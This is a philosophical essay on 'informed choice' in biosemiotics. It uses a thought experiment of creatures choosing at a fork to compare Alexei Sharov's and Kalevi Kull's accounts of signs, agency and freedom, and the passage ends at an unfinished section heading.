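# Informed choice in agents: acting on signs and being free to act otherwise

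## What an informed choice is

An informed choice is a selection among possible actions that depends on something the agent senses or remembers and that bears on its goals. The term belongs to biosemiotics, which joins biology to the study of signs and meaning. The biologist Alexei Sharov gave it a central place in the field. His *Mind, Agency, and Biosemiotics* (2018) lists autonomy, informed choice and goal-directedness as the requirements of agency, and traces human cognition back through simpler forms of agency in animals, plants and single cells. The concept therefore has to apply to bacteria as well as people. It also raises the old question of whether a creature that did one thing was free to do another.

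### Three creatures at a fork

Suppose a path forks and food lies at the end of one arm, chosen at random with equal odds before each visit. A lamp at the fork points to the correct arm nine times in ten. One creature tosses a coin to choose an arm, another always turns left, and a third always goes where the lamp points. Over a hundred visits, the coin-tosser and the left-turner can each expect to eat about fifty times, and the lamp-follower about ninety.

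All three have the same two options. An option is an action an agent is able to take in a given situation, whether or not it ever takes it. The left-turner never goes right, but going right is still an option for it, because nothing blocks the right arm and it has the legs to walk there. A large part of the dispute about freedom is over what counts as being "able". If someone walled up the right arm, all three would have only one option and so nothing to select.

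The coin-tosser is unpredictable and the left-turner is completely predictable, but they eat equally well because neither one's turn has anything to do with where the food is. Both make a blind choice, which is a selection among options that does not depend on any sign of the situation. Being unpredictable does not make a choice informed, and an informed choice can be fully predictable, since anyone who can see the lamp can predict the lamp-follower perfectly.

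A sign is something an agent senses or stores that stands for something else and guides what the agent does. The coin guides the coin-tosser in a way, but it stands for nothing at the fork. The lamp stands for the food's location, and the lamp-follower's turn depends on it, so the turn is an informed choice. A memory could also be a sign. If the food tended to stay in one place, a creature could store where it last ate and go back there, but that memory is useless when the food moves at random.

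An informed choice can be wrong. On one visit in ten the lamp points the wrong way and the lamp-follower goes hungry, though it chose exactly as it did on the other nine. A creature that always goes against the lamp eats only about ten times in a hundred, less often than the coin-tosser, yet its turns depend on the lamp as closely as the lamp-follower's do. By the definition, it makes informed choices but uses the information badly. This result is slightly awkward, but such creatures are perhaps rare in nature, since a lineage of them would not last long. Sharov (2022) points out in *Consciousness and Learning from the Biosemiotic Perspective* that habits of interpretation arise through evolution, development and learning, and so generally benefit the agent that has them.

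Signs can also guide an action after it has begun. In Sharov's account, agents both select and execute actions on the basis of internal goals and signs. A creature that turns left at the fork selects an action, and if it then slows down as the smell of food grows stronger, it regulates an action already under way. In a corridor without forks, a creature could regulate its pace by smell without having an arm to select, although the distinction is less clear if every change of pace counts as a selection among speeds. The coin-tosser picks its arm blindly but may still slow down at the right moment, so "blind" describes a particular selection rather than the whole animal.

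### What makes the lamp a sign

The left-turner walks under the same lamp as the lamp-follower but doesn't use it to choose a direction. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's account of signs explains the difference. He divided a sign into three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* calls the sign-vehicle, the object and the interpretant. The vehicle is the feature that signifies, the object is what it signifies, and the interpretant is the understanding it produces in whoever interprets it. A molehill on a lawn, for example, is a sign of moles because moles make molehills. Its colour and size matter little, since they depend on the soil and the size of the mole. At the fork, the vehicle is the direction in which the lamp points (its colour and brightness play no part), the object is the location of the food, and the interpretant is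 the lamp-follower's understanding of the lamp, which at its simplest is just a readiness to turn that way. For Peirce a thing signifies only when something interprets it, so the lamp is not a sign for the left-turner, which doesn't interpret it.

Peirce's definition refers to an effect "upon a person", and many people in semiotics have resisted extending it to a beetle or a bacterium. In *Towards Synthesis of Biology and Semiotics*, Sharov, Maran and Tønnessen (2015) state the main idea of their field as that life and semiosis are coextensive. Semiosis is the process in which something is taken as a sign and interpreted. They concede that only a few semioticians have accepted that all living organisms use signs to guide their activity. Sharov also thinks that Peirce's scheme needs simplifying for the simplest cases. On Sharov's view, signs in the earliest agents activated or regulated actions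 directly, without involving an object, and the capacity to perceive and categorise objects evolved later. A very simple lamp-follower might turn towards the light without taking the light to be about food or anything else.

Peirce's scheme covers a single act of interpretation. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) described the loop of sensing and acting in which such acts occur, and called it the functional circle. *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men* (von Uexküll, 1934) gives the example of a tick. The female has no eyes, but her light-sensitive skin guides her up to the tip of a twig, where she waits. When she smells butyric acid, which the skin glands of mammals give off, she lets herself drop. If she lands on something warm, she looks for a hairless spot and burrows in. If it is cold, she has missed and climbs back up. Each act changes what she senses next, which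 leads to another act. *Theoretical Biology* (von Uexküll, 1926) held that every such circle is in principle closed, even when only a smell or a slight movement reveals an enemy. The lamp-follower also goes through a functional circle when it sees the lamp, turns, meets the smell, slows and eats.

The tick also helps show what "bears on its goals" means. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, a newer translation of the same book, von Uexküll (1934) says the tick picks butyric acid out of everything around it the way a gourmet picks only the raisins out of a cake. The acid matters because it has biological significance for the tick. The tick can also go wrong in the same way as the lamp-follower. In experiments, ticks that had broken through artificial membranes drank any fluid at the right temperature, so they responded to the sign even when there was no blood.

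Von Uexküll claimed more than this for the tick. He imagined a physiologist objecting that the tick's behavior is only a chain of reflexes, from receptor to nerve to muscle, with no operator. He answered that every living cell is an operator. A muscle contracts in response to any outside influence, so he concluded that its cells must each perceive a stimulus in their own terms, whereas a machine part only passes on motion. This is not very convincing, because a burglar alarm also gives the same response to whatever trips it. Later biosemioticians can do without the argument. Sharov and Tønnessen (2021), in *Semiotic Agency*, assume that simple agents can interpret signs mechanistically, which lets them extend the analysis to ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins), computers and robots. If they are right, the lamp-follower would still be using a sign even if someone could describe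 it completely as a mechanism.

### From choice to agency

Sharov and Tønnessen also gave the definition that ties informed choice most directly to agency. Their book, as quoted by Sharov, defines semiotic agency as a "capacity for acting purposefully and using signs to make informed choices". Agents can acquire their goals by evolution or learning, or have them imprinted by the parental agents that produced them, so they need not work out their purposes for themselves. Sharov also counts autonomous parts of organisms, and units made of several organisms, as agents. On this definition, the lamp-follower qualifies if it goes to the fork in order to eat, however it acquired that aim.

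The coin-tosser may have the same aim. It is at the fork to find food, it acts on its own account, and it has two options, but it has no information about which way to turn. Whether this weakens its agency or only its chance of finding food depends on how strictly one reads "informed" in the definition.

In a 2015 review, Tønnessen used questionnaires and a reading of the literature to map how biosemioticians use the terms "agent" and "agency". As Sharov and colleagues summarise it, he found no consensus on the terms, but most biosemioticians appeared to agree on certain core attributes: goal-directedness, self-governed activity, the processing of semiosis and choice of action, all of them vital to the functioning of the living system. Choice of action is thus a standard part of the concept and not peculiar to Sharov. The survey supports little beyond that, because it records how people in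 a small field use a word, and Tønnessen himself warned that the shared notion does not cover every use. The list also names semiosis and choice separately, without specifying whether one has to guide the other, whereas the phrase "informed choice" links the two.

The claim also affects how we explain evolution. Sharov argues that the complex pattern of the peacock's tail could evolve only if peahens could tell patterns apart and value some above others. He concludes that organisms making informed, conscious choices often do the selecting that drives evolution. More happens inside a peahen at a display than inside a creature at a fork, but both have several options and use a sign to choose between them.

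### Could the lamp-follower have gone the other way?

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, there is no agreement on whether it is true, or even on whether anyone could find out. People often confuse determinism with fate. If the creature were fated to reach the left arm, it would end up there no matter what it saw or did. Under determinism, it goes left because of the lamp, and it would have gone right if the lamp had pointed right. A determined event can also be unpredictable. The flick of a thumb may fix every detail of a coin's fall even if nobody can predict how the coin will land. So the coin-tosser's future may be no more open than the left-turner's.

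When the lamp points left, the lamp-follower goes left, as it always does. It could have gone right in the sense that its legs would have carried it there, nothing stood in the way, and it does go right on other visits, when the lamp points right. But if everything were exactly as it was, including the lamp, the creature's hunger and the state of every nerve, it would go left again. If determinism is true, no other outcome was compatible with the past and the laws of nature. An option was supposed to be an action the agent is *able* to take. If the creature was not able to go right, it had only one option and so made no choice, even though it appeared to make an informed one.

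How threatening this seems depends largely on which causes one considers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted sees that the game is on, feels a bit thirsty and goes to the fridge for a beer. Those causes look like good reasons for getting a beer. But if we say that the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, entails Ted's trip to the fridge, he starts to look like a marionette. The lamp-follower's turn also has both kinds of cause. The lamp and the hunger are what ought to move a well-informed creature, but the state of the world before it hatched is not, and the creature had no say in it.

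One might try to help the creature by letting it ignore the lamp on one visit in four and toss a coin instead, assuming the coin is truly random. It now eats on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8 of its visits, down from 0.9. In general, if it tosses the coin on a fraction *p* of visits, it eats on 0.9 − 0.4*p* of them. The more often its choice is left open in this way, the less it eats, and its choice is open only on the visits when it chooses blindly. This is presumably not what people want when they want a choice to be free. Some biosemioticians think their field has something better to offer. Jarmużewski (2026) argues that it can accommodate freedom, agency and choice in a new way, and Sharov proposes that signs steer an agent where its state leaves the path open.

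The views differ on three questions. The first is when a response to a signal counts as a choice. When a tick lets go at the smell of butyric acid, the question is whether the tick selected that response from among options or the acid simply triggered it. The second is what an untaken option contributes. On a day when the food is on the left, the right arm plays no part in getting the lamp-follower to it, yet without that arm there would be nothing to select. The left-turner also has a right arm, but never uses it. The third is whether informed choice is enough for agency. Someone could build a lamp-follower out of a light sensor and two motors, and it would reach the food nine times in ten.

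## Sharov's view: signs steer where the agent's state leaves the path open

*Pragmatics and biosemiotics* (Sharov 2002) also places the freedom of agents at forks, though most of these are not physical forks in a path. The present condition of a living system usually settles what it will do next. But at certain unstable points, which mathematicians call bifurcations, the system could go in more than one direction, and a very small difference is enough to determine which.

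### Body and memory

Sharov sorts an agent's characteristics into two groups. Macro-characters belong to its structure, or "hardware". For the lamp-follower, they include its legs, its weight and its position in front of the two arms. Micro-characters belong to its memory, genome or "software", and include the trace that the lamp leaves in its nerves. The macro-state (all the macro-characters at one moment) fixes the next macro-state except at a bifurcation, where micro-characters can also affect the direction. Once the lamp-follower is halfway down the left arm, its legs and the walls will bring it to the end. At the fork, its body is as ready to go right as left, so the trace of the lamp determines which way it goes.

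Sharov says that freedom rests on "a limited causal determinism", by which he means that an agent's state does not fully determine what the agent does. This is compatible with determinism, because he leaves memory out of his description of the state, and memory determines what the state leaves open. He argues that without this distinction between state and memory there would be no control of actions, no freedom and therefore no agents.

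The picture comes from embryology, where the biologist Conrad Waddington imagined a developing organism moving through a landscape of branching paths. Sharov (1992), in *Biosemiotics*, compared information to the switches on a branching railway. Genes determine which path development takes, but they do not create the paths. Sharov listed five conditions for information to steer a system. The system must be active of its own accord, because information directs activity but does not power it. The micro-characters must be tiny compared with the structure. The system's stable paths must fork, the micro-characters must influence which branch the system takes, and the forks must be protected from outside noise. The last condition would fail if a gust of wind blew the lamp-follower into the left arm whatever the lamp showed.

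The left-turner seems to meet all five conditions if its habit is stored in its genome or memory, because a micro-character then steers it left at every fork. But its choice is still blind, because nothing connects the habit to where the food is today. Control by memory is therefore not enough for an informed choice.

A fork is also necessary. Sharov defines the meaning of information as the change it makes to the probabilities of a system's possible paths. He gives the example of a man serving a life sentence with no chance of escape, for whom information about the outside world has no meaning because it cannot change what he will do. The lamp would likewise have no meaning if a wall blocked the right arm. The prisoner example is a little overstated, since news from outside could still change what he thinks, and Sharov himself allows for an "ideal" meaning, which is an effect on the course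 of thought.

Some forks exist only because of what happened at an earlier one. In the fruit fly, a gene that sets the pattern of wing veins has a meaning only if the fly grows wings, and another gene can prevent that. Many ordinary options also depend on earlier events. For example, a person can choose which of two books to read only if they have learned to read.

### Perceiving, associating, acting

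To connect memory with the world, Sharov defines a sign as a relation between micro- and macro-characters that an agent can expect to be useful. An agent can expect this without being conscious of it if evolution has confirmed the link between the sign and some benefit, as it has for male moths that fly towards a female's scent.

He builds all signs from three elementary kinds:

- A perception sign links the agent's own condition, or its surroundings, to a micro-character. Mammals, for instance, measure the concentration of carbon dioxide in their blood.
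- An association sign links micro-characters to one another, such as a perceived signal to a stored command.
- An action sign links a micro-character to an action that changes the macro-state. A gene responsible for some metabolic function is an example.

The lamp-follower needs all three. Perception links the lamp to a trace in its nerves, association links the trace to a command to turn, and action links the command to its legs. The left-turner needs only an action sign. The creature that always goes against the lamp differs from the lamp-follower only in its associations.

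In this view, Peirce's signs are longer chains of the same parts. When a person sees smoke, the visual image activates the concept of smoke, which activates the associated concept of fire, which may lead to action. The image and the two concepts are successive interpretants of one sign. Such a chain is more useful than a direct link from smoke to running away, because someone with the concept of fire can run, fetch water or warm their hands, depending on what they want.

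None of these links follows from the physics of smoke or lamps. In *Pathways to the Origin and Evolution of Meanings in the Universe*, Sharov and Mikhailovsky (2024) write that a sign's form, rather than its matter or energy, prompts an agent to act. The lamp sends the creature left without pushing it, and could have sent it right if the creature had formed a different association.

In *The origin and evolution of signs*, Sharov gives the example of an insect that can keep developing or go dormant. Dormancy is better if winter is near. Day length does not directly help or harm the insect, but days shorten as winter approaches, so insects came to use shorter days as a signal for dormancy, and the signal acquired a value. Sharov calls an action "true" if it is the best one available. By that standard, organisms also make false moves, as when plants flower in a mild winter, but they can tolerate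 such mistakes if they are rare and not fatal.

Some agents have no concepts. In *Towards a Biosemiotic Theory of Evolution*, Sharov (2021) calls the simplest agents protosemiotic. Their signs trigger actions without standing for objects. He includes bacteria and other cells without a nucleus in this group, and says they live "in a solipsistic world", with no separate pathways for signals from inside and outside. In eusemiosis, a more advanced kind of sign use, agents attribute signs to objects that they can recognise and sort into categories. He thinks eusemiosis appeared with cells that have a nucleus, which can crawl over surfaces and recognise and swallow food particles.

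Temperature sensing illustrates the difference. A simple agent may have a receptor for its own body warmth without registering that its surroundings are equally warm. According to Sharov, more advanced agents tell the two apart by treating whatever their own activity does not affect as environment. People sometimes summarise the distinction as one between knowing how to respond to a sign ("know-how") and knowing what it stands for ("know-what").

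Know-how alone is a weak requirement, and *Fictionalism of Anticipation* (2021) argues that quite simple dynamical systems already meet it. In *Towards the semiotic paradigm in biology* (1998), Sharov wrote that primitive organisms "don't make any decisions", because their structure and environment predetermine their behaviour. By 2018 he was listing informed choice as a requirement of all agency, including that of single cells. He may have changed his mind, but it seems more likely that he came to use "choice" for something less than a decision, since his fork model never required the agent to deliberate.

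### Why water does not choose its shape

Like the lamp-follower, water behaves differently in different environments, taking one shape in a jug and another in a bowl. Sharov denies that water selects its shape. He argues that the vessel induces the shape in the passive liquid, and his evidence is that water does not learn. An agent in a new environment tries various actions until it finds a satisfactory one. Water also takes a moment to settle, which an observer might mistake for trial and error, so Sharov adds a further test. An agent remembers what worked and finds the right action faster next time, whereas water fills the same vessel no faster however often someone pours it in.

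Taken alone, this test is too broad. A sheet of paper folds more easily along an old crease, so it too "responds" faster the second time, but it isn't choosing to fold. The sheet has no goal, and Sharov can answer the objection because he also holds that nobody can tell freedom from randomness in a system without values or goals.

The example of the creatures at the fork supports Sharov's view. Suppose an observer records only which way the lamp-follower turns. The food is equally likely to be in either arm, so the creature goes left about half the time, in no particular order, just like the coin-tosser. Comparing its turns with the lamp would reveal a pattern, but that would not distinguish the creature from water, whose shape follows the shape of the jug. To tell the lamp-follower from both the coin and the water, an observer must know that it is seeking food and see that it eats ninety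 times in a hundred instead of fifty.

The learning test also excludes too much. A lamp-follower that hatched with its response would turn correctly on its first visit and never get faster. Sharov therefore counts the lineage, the whole sequence of ancestors and descendants, as an agent that learns. Natural selection is its form of perception, because the survival of some individuals gives the lineage information about which genomes suit the environment. This is a very inefficient way to learn, since, he says, individuals die for each bit of information. He treats development similarly. An individual caterpillar has hardly any options besides turning into a butterfly or dying, but its lineage might produce a different butterfly or change the timing.

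This preserves the test by placing some of the choice outside the creature being observed. That may be right for the caterpillar, but it is less convincing for the lamp-follower, which still faces two arms on every visit and uses the lamp to pick one. Sharov and Mikhailovsky also accept that some agents, such as ribosomes, interpret signs without being able to acquire new meanings. It therefore seems better to treat learning as good evidence that a system interprets signs than as a condition for doing so.

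### What knowing another way is worth

Goals are central to this theory, and Sharov tries to make them measurable as values. One of his diagrams shows how values depend on knowledge. An agent in state *a* can change into state *d*. It could also reach state *b*, which is more valuable, but it does not know how. Once it learns how, it prefers *b* to *d*, and the value of state *a* goes up.

Suppose, for example, that *b* is worth 10, *d* is worth 4, and a value one step away counts for half. Before the agent learns the route from *a* to *b*, *a* is worth ½ × 4 = 2. Afterwards it is worth ½ × 10 = 5, although only the agent's memory has changed. If the agent had instead learned the way to a state worth 3, *a* would still be worth 2, because the agent would keep choosing *d*. So on this scheme, a new option adds to an agent's value only if it beats the options the agent already knows, at least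 while the values of the states stay the same.

In Sharov's theory, agents are systems that act to increase their value. He admits that his definition of value is circular, because it makes value proportional to the rate at which value is generated. This may seem to make the theory empty, but he replies that mathematics easily handles equations with the same variable on both sides. He points to the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher, who noticed in 1930 that biologists and economists face the same calculation. A machine's present value depends on the income it will generate, and an organism's reproductive value depends on the offspring it will leave.

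It helps to see such an equation solved. Take an insect with two stages. Half of the eggs become adults by the next season. Each adult lays six eggs and has an even chance of surviving to the next season itself. A population like this comes to double every season, so an egg or an adult next season counts for half of what it would count for now. If *E* is the value of an egg and *A* the value of an adult, then

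*E* = ½ × ½*A*

*A* = ½ × (6*E* + ½*A*)

The values of an egg and an adult depend on each other, but both equations give *A* = 4*E*, so an adult is worth four eggs. Only the choice of unit is arbitrary, as it is with money. For larger populations, the same method finds the left eigenvector of the matrix that describes survival and reproduction.

The result also explains egg-laying behaviour. A butterfly loses some reproductive value when it lays an egg, and Sharov's rule is that laying is worthwhile if the butterfly and the egg together have more value than the butterfly had before. In the example, laying is worthwhile if the adult loses less than a quarter of its value for each egg.

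So the circle in the definition is harmless, but the reply is incomplete, because one could write similar equations for sparks and flames, which also produce more of each other, and a flame is not an agent. Sharov accepts that a system can organise and reproduce itself without being an agent. In his 2021 paper he adds that agents control their flow of energy and enable their descendants to repeat the same changes, which requires heredity and therefore signs. Mules present the opposite problem, because they leave no offspring but plainly interpret signals. In his 2002 paper he answers that an agent can get its values from other systems, as offspring do from their parents, and need not reproduce to have them.

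Sharov's account is also circular in a second way, which the equations do not address. In the 2002 paper, he says that the actions a system prefers have higher value for it, and also that agents choose the actions they expect to increase their value. To find out what an agent expects, he suggests observing its behaviour and inferring a model of the world in which that behaviour would be best. By this method, the left-turner is acting sensibly on the belief that food is always on the left. If an observer can always supply a suitable belief, no behaviour could count against the theory. Sharov's older definition, in the 1992 paper, avoids this problem by measuring the value of information by what it contributes to survival and reproduction. One can then count how often the left-turner eats and find that its habit has no more value than choosing by coin toss.

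### Functions that no one has used yet

It is unclear whether going to *b* was an option for the agent in the diagram before it learned the way. Its body could have made the trip, but nothing in its memory pointed there. Sharov similarly describes an animal acting on instinct as carrying out its routine without realising "that it can be done in other way". His phrase implies that another way exists and that the animal lacks only the knowledge of it.

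He makes the point more generally in the 2021 paper, where he says that every part of an organism, whether an organ, a cell or a complex of proteins, has many potential functions, including some it has never performed. He compares these parts to a screwdriver, which is designed for turning screws but can also serve as a ruler, a lever or a weapon. He concludes only that it is "conceivable" that organisms use their parts in unusual ways.

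Sharov suggests that these unused functions are the raw material for later adaptations. When conditions change, an organism may respond by putting some part to a new use. At first its offspring do not inherit the change, but after several repeats the chemical controls on its genes may come to support it, and mutations can stabilise it later. Sharov only sketches this idea in a short commentary and offers no experiment for it. His screwdriver comparison supports the claim that parts have spare capacities, but a screwdriver becomes a lever when a person sees that it could be one. The comparison therefore does not explain how an organism without foresight finds new uses for its parts.

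Many unused options are easier to account for because the agent already has instructions for them. In *Semiotics of Potential Meanings*, Sharov describes memory as a collection of passive signs that an organism activates when it needs them, and he remarks that it would be a disaster if they were all active at once. A bacterium may carry genes for digesting a sugar it has never met. In the fork model, it has the micro-character for that action and lacks only the signal. The screwdriver's use as a lever is different because the structure allows it but no stored sign leads to it.

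Sharov holds that a possibility can be real even if the agent does not know about it. He also holds that what we learn today can change our view of which possibilities agents had in the past. If a biologist discovers that an extinct animal could have digested a plant it never ate, then the animal had that capacity all along. On this view, the right arm fully counts as a potential option for the left-turner, because its legs could take it there and it lacks only an association between the lamp and the turn.

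### Putting memory back into the state

Sharov's gap between state and behaviour depends on leaving memory out of the state, and it seems to close if memory is included. The lamp-follower's macro-state leaves both arms open, but its macro-state together with the trace of the lamp may not. A physicist can describe body and memory together, and that description may contain no open forks.

Sharov considered a similar objection in 1998. He was criticising cybernetics, the study of control systems, for treating organisms as boxes with fixed responses to signals. For example, adrenaline goes into a liver cell and glucose comes out. The obvious fix is to add more inputs and internal states. He replied that this could work if we knew all the possible inputs and their interpretations, but that evolution could then produce nothing new and humans could have no free will. Neither part of his reply is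 very strong. A liver cell has its internal states whether or not we can list them all. And someone who doubts that humans have free will won't reject a model for leaving it out.

A better reply, I think, would be one that Sharov does not quite give.

It drops the idea that the gap is an absence of causes. If the lamp-follower's body is kept exactly as it is at the fork and only the trace in its nerves is changed, it goes the other way. If what the prisoner remembers is changed, he stays where he is. Water has no separate memory that anyone could change. This remains true even if we count memory as part of the state, and even if the whole system is deterministic. Saying that the state leaves the path open then means that the body permits several actions and a sign settles which one happens.

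This is enough to distinguish the lamp-follower from the water, and for informed choice. It does not show that the creature could have turned right with everything, including its memory, exactly the same. The philosopher Christian List defends a stronger two-level view, in which an agent's options can be truly open even if its physics is deterministic. Sharov sometimes goes further too. In the 1998 paper, he wrote that biosemiotics denies every form of observer-independent determinism, a much stronger claim than the fork model requires.

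Real chance in the agent might leave its path open. Van Hateren (2015), in *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena*, argues that a strict separation between a system's controlling and controlled parts matters only if one describes the system as deterministic. He sees no need for the separation if the system is partly random in the right way. But Sharov cannot easily adopt this solution, because his fifth condition protects the forks from outside noise so that information can act on them reliably. Chance inside the agent might not violate the wording of that condition, but it would still determine which path the agent takes at the fork, which is the role Sharov gives to the sign.

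The reply from control also has a weakness, because it depends on a line between body and memory. In animals with brains, and in cells with genomes, the line is fairly clear. In the simplest self-reproducing chemical systems there may be none. Sharov raised this problem himself in 1999, when he wrote that Waddington's switches presuppose a separation of genotype and phenotype that the earliest systems did not have. He proposed that something is a sign because of its value to a system that sustains itself, and that it need not be a small signal that the system amplifies. Three years later he used the forks again and said that there could be no agents without the two groups of characters. The two positions are consistent only if the earliest interpreters of signs were not yet agents, which he does not say.

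The 1992 paper attributes a greater freedom to humans, who can choose which goals to pursue as well as how to pursue them. Their highest values take so long to test that natural selection may not act on them within a person's lifetime. Sharov concludes that the will is always free. But other causes, such as upbringing, could determine a person's values just as firmly as selection.

In all these cases Sharov looks for something that determines which path the agent takes, whether a gene, a memory or a value. Kalevi Kull, a fellow biosemiotician, would doubt that the agent chooses at all when a stored rule already determines the path, since on his rival account choice begins where an agent's rules no longer determine what it does.

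## Kull and Hoffmeyer: choice begins where rules run out

Suppose the lamp-follower can also smell food from the fork. On many visits the lamp and the smell lead to the same arm, but today the lamp points left and the smell comes from the right. The creature has habits of following both lamps and smells, and it cannot act on both. For Kull, choice begins with this conflict. *Choosing and learning* (Kull, 2018) defines semiosis as choosing between options that are present at the same time. When a single rule settles the turn, the creature has nothing to choose between, however useful the lamp is.

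### Two rules at once

Kull arrives at this definition through Peirce. A sign-vehicle by itself is ambiguous because it could refer to various objects. Interpreting it means settling on one of them, and Kull identifies that decision with Peirce's interpretant. If a vehicle had only one possible reading, an organism could convert it using a fixed table, as a telegraph clerk converts Morse. Kull calls such a table a code and says that codes alone do not make meaning.

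The options are habits that the organism brings from its past. They become options when they are incompatible, meaning that they apply to the same situation but lead to different actions. Kull calls this a "don't-know-what-to-do" situation. It requires at least two habits, so a single receptor can't produce it. But he thinks it may not require a nervous system, because picking one of several options takes neither a preference nor a strategy.

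A computer program might contain the instruction "if the lamp points left, go left, else go right". Kull denies that this gives the program real options. Once the program tests the lamp, only one command applies, so left and right are never available at the same time. Adding a rule such as "if the lamp and the smell disagree, follow the lamp" would only remove the conflict in advance.

Kull infers from this that choice needs a present moment with some length. Two rules can clash only if both are there together, and if possibilities came up one at a time, the organism would have nothing to choose between. In an essay on animal worlds, *O logice zwierzęcych umweltów*, Kull (2023) adds that an organism must recognise its possibilities and that recognition takes time, so the moment cannot be an instant. The psychologist William James called this short stretch the specious present. In an interview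 by Viana (2025), *O tamanho do self, problemas não resolvidos na biosemiótica e o sentido da ciência*, Kull says it lasts under a second. He gives the example of seeing many books on a shelf at once, and says that no cause prescribes whether you look first at a book on the left or on the right.

### The jump of an eye

His main example is similar. Eyes move in quick jumps called saccades. When there is enough light, the visual field contains many points where the eye could settle. Receptors, nerve cells and muscles together turn the eye to one of them. In Peirce's terms, the pattern across the whole field is the vehicle, the part of the image the eye settles on becomes the object, and the decision to turn is the interpretant.

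Suppose a wall has a red dot on the left and a fly crawling on the right, and the eye tends to go to both bright colours and movement. Kull would identify the conflicting options with systems in the brain that each prepare a movement. Before the eye jumps, both the dot and the fly are candidates, and the jump makes one of them the thing looked at. Kull counts this as a choice even if nobody intends or notices it. He accepts that an outside observer will see a process with stages, but holds that for the agent it all falls within one moment.

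The example shows how little a choice might require. It is less helpful for deciding whether the choice is free, since a mechanism could easily produce a jump that nobody intends. Kull himself remarks that research on such decisions has turned to predicting them.

### How a choice hardens into a code

Kull thinks a choice can be predictable and still be a choice. A choice usually leaves a trace that influences later choices, and he calls such traces memory. They motivate the organism to choose one way rather than another, so an observer who knows its past can often predict what it will do.

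Suppose that, for the creature at the fork, the lamp is right on nine visits in ten and the smell on six in ten, with independent errors. In a hundred visits, both will be right on about 54 and they will disagree on about 42, with the lamp right on 36 of those and the smell on 6. A creature that favours neither sign will get about half of the disagreements right, so it will eat about 54 + 21 = 75 times. If success strengthens the habit it just used, it will come to favour the lamp and then eat about 54 + 36 = 90 times in a hundred visits.

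At this stage the creature is predictable, but it may still be able to follow the smell instead of the lamp. Kull (2023), in *Further considerations on semiosis in evolution*, says that a choice remains free as long as the agent can still behave against its motivation. With more repetition, the creature can lose that ability. Its habit has then become a mechanical code, and Kull says that relearning is no longer possible. If someone rewires the lamp to point at random, a creature that can still choose may go back to the smell and eat 60 times in a hundred, while one whose habit has become a code will eat only 50.

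Breathing keeps oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood steady almost automatically, but in bad air an animal can either breathe faster or move somewhere else. Kull takes this as a sign that some choice remains.

The genetic code has become a fixed rule that leaves a cell no choice. Kull contrasts it with the sound "ia", which a person who speaks both Russian and Estonian can take as the Russian for "I" or the Estonian for "and". He says even the slightest freedom of this kind is enough for interpretation. In a cell, small molecules called transfer RNAs match each triplet of genetic letters to an amino acid. Chemistry doesn't require these particular pairings, and a few organisms use slightly different ones. But Kull points out that a cell doesn't have these alternatives available at the same time to choose between, so on his view matching a triplet to its amino acid is not interpretation.

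### Where Kull parts from Sharov

Sharov counts ribosomes, which use exactly these pairings, among the simple agents that interpret signs mechanically. Kull would say that a ribosome only applies a code. They would also disagree about the original lamp-follower, which has one sign and always follows it. Sharov would call its turn at the fork an informed choice simply because a stored association steers it, while Kull would say that the association removes the choice.

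Sharov and Kull also disagree about goals. Sharov holds that nobody can tell freedom from randomness in a system without goals or values. In the 2023 paper, Kull says that an agent needs no purpose to make a choice, and that purpose does not distinguish choice from chance. He uses "arbitrary choice" to mean a free decision for any one of the available possibilities. He says living systems can choose because the physical work they do makes them independent of small random fluctuations.

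When the creature first meets a lamp and a smell that conflict, each habit responds to a sign, but no further sign guides the choice between the habits. So the choice that Kull regards as most clearly free is uninformed. He would presumably answer that this soon changes, because the first choice leaves a trace and the next can depend on it. That is plausible, but it means that the creature's choices become better informed as they approach the point at which he would stop calling them choices.

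Kull's standard has an advantage over Sharov's in explaining why we hesitate to say that a thermostat chooses to turn on the heating, even though it responds to something that stands for the room's temperature. The thermostat has one rule and nothing that could conflict with it. The disadvantage is that many ordinary cases of using a sign well no longer count as choices.

### Could a parallel computer do the same?

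Kull objects to "if x then y, else z" because its steps happen one after another. Many computers do several things at once, which raises the question of whether such a computer could have real options.

A machine could have two processors running side by side, one holding the command "left" and the other "right", each with some strength. At every step, each command loses half the strength that the other one had, and a command that reaches zero drops out. If left starts at 5 and right at 4, they go to 3 and 1.5, then to 2.25 and 0, so the machine goes left. If both start at 4, they go to 2, then 1, then ½, and keep halving without reaching zero. The two commands are incompatible and present at the same time, and in the tied case the rules never produce a decision.

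A single processor could do the same job by changing left first and right second. From a tie at 4, left drops to 2, but right then loses only half of left's new strength and stands at 3. Right then wins. The order of the steps has settled an even conflict, which is a fair illustration of Kull's worry. But a programmer can easily prevent this by storing both old strengths before changing either. The single processor then gives the same results as the pair. So a computer can reproduce the effects of simultaneity, at least in this sense, even if it takes one step at a time.

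Kull could correctly reply that the subtraction is itself an algorithm, so the two commands were never truly incompatible. But the nerve cells behind a jump of the eye may also work by something like subtraction, and his example gives no reason to think otherwise. The tie is a harder problem for him. A random nudge would break it, but Kull says in the essay on animal worlds that neither determinism nor a fixed probability distribution provides the freedom that interpretation needs. His wording doesn't exclude a probability that shifts with experience, but a program that learns can have one too. That leaves a decision by the agent that is neither determined nor random, which Kull names without explaining how it comes about.

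The argument from simultaneity to freedom also has a gap, because causes that act at the same time can still together determine the result. When two weights press on the pans of a balance at the same moment, the heavier one determines which way it tips. Similarly, when we see a shelf of books all at once, our experience puts them in no order, but something in the brain may still make us look left.

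Jarmużewski partly defends Kull on this point. His *Freedom in Evolution* separates two conditions that philosophers often set for free will. "Leeway" is the ability to do otherwise under identical conditions, and "sourcehood" is being the source of one's own action. He allows that options may be simultaneous "only" phenomenally, that is, for the organism, but argues that this simultaneity is real enough on the organism's own time scale and can have effects there. He also concedes that the alternatives are not present in the strong sense that leeway requires. He would rather ask which options are relevant as circumstances change than whether an organism could have acted differently in identical circumstances.

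This position is sensible, but it concedes a lot, because if the alternatives are open only from the organism's point of view, every choice Kull describes could still take place even if determinism were true. Jarmużewski also cites fruit flies and bacteria, which move at random and keep the movements that turn out to be useful, as a natural case of being able to do otherwise. By Kull's standard, the random movements would not count as freedom.

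### Is the present moment an explanation?

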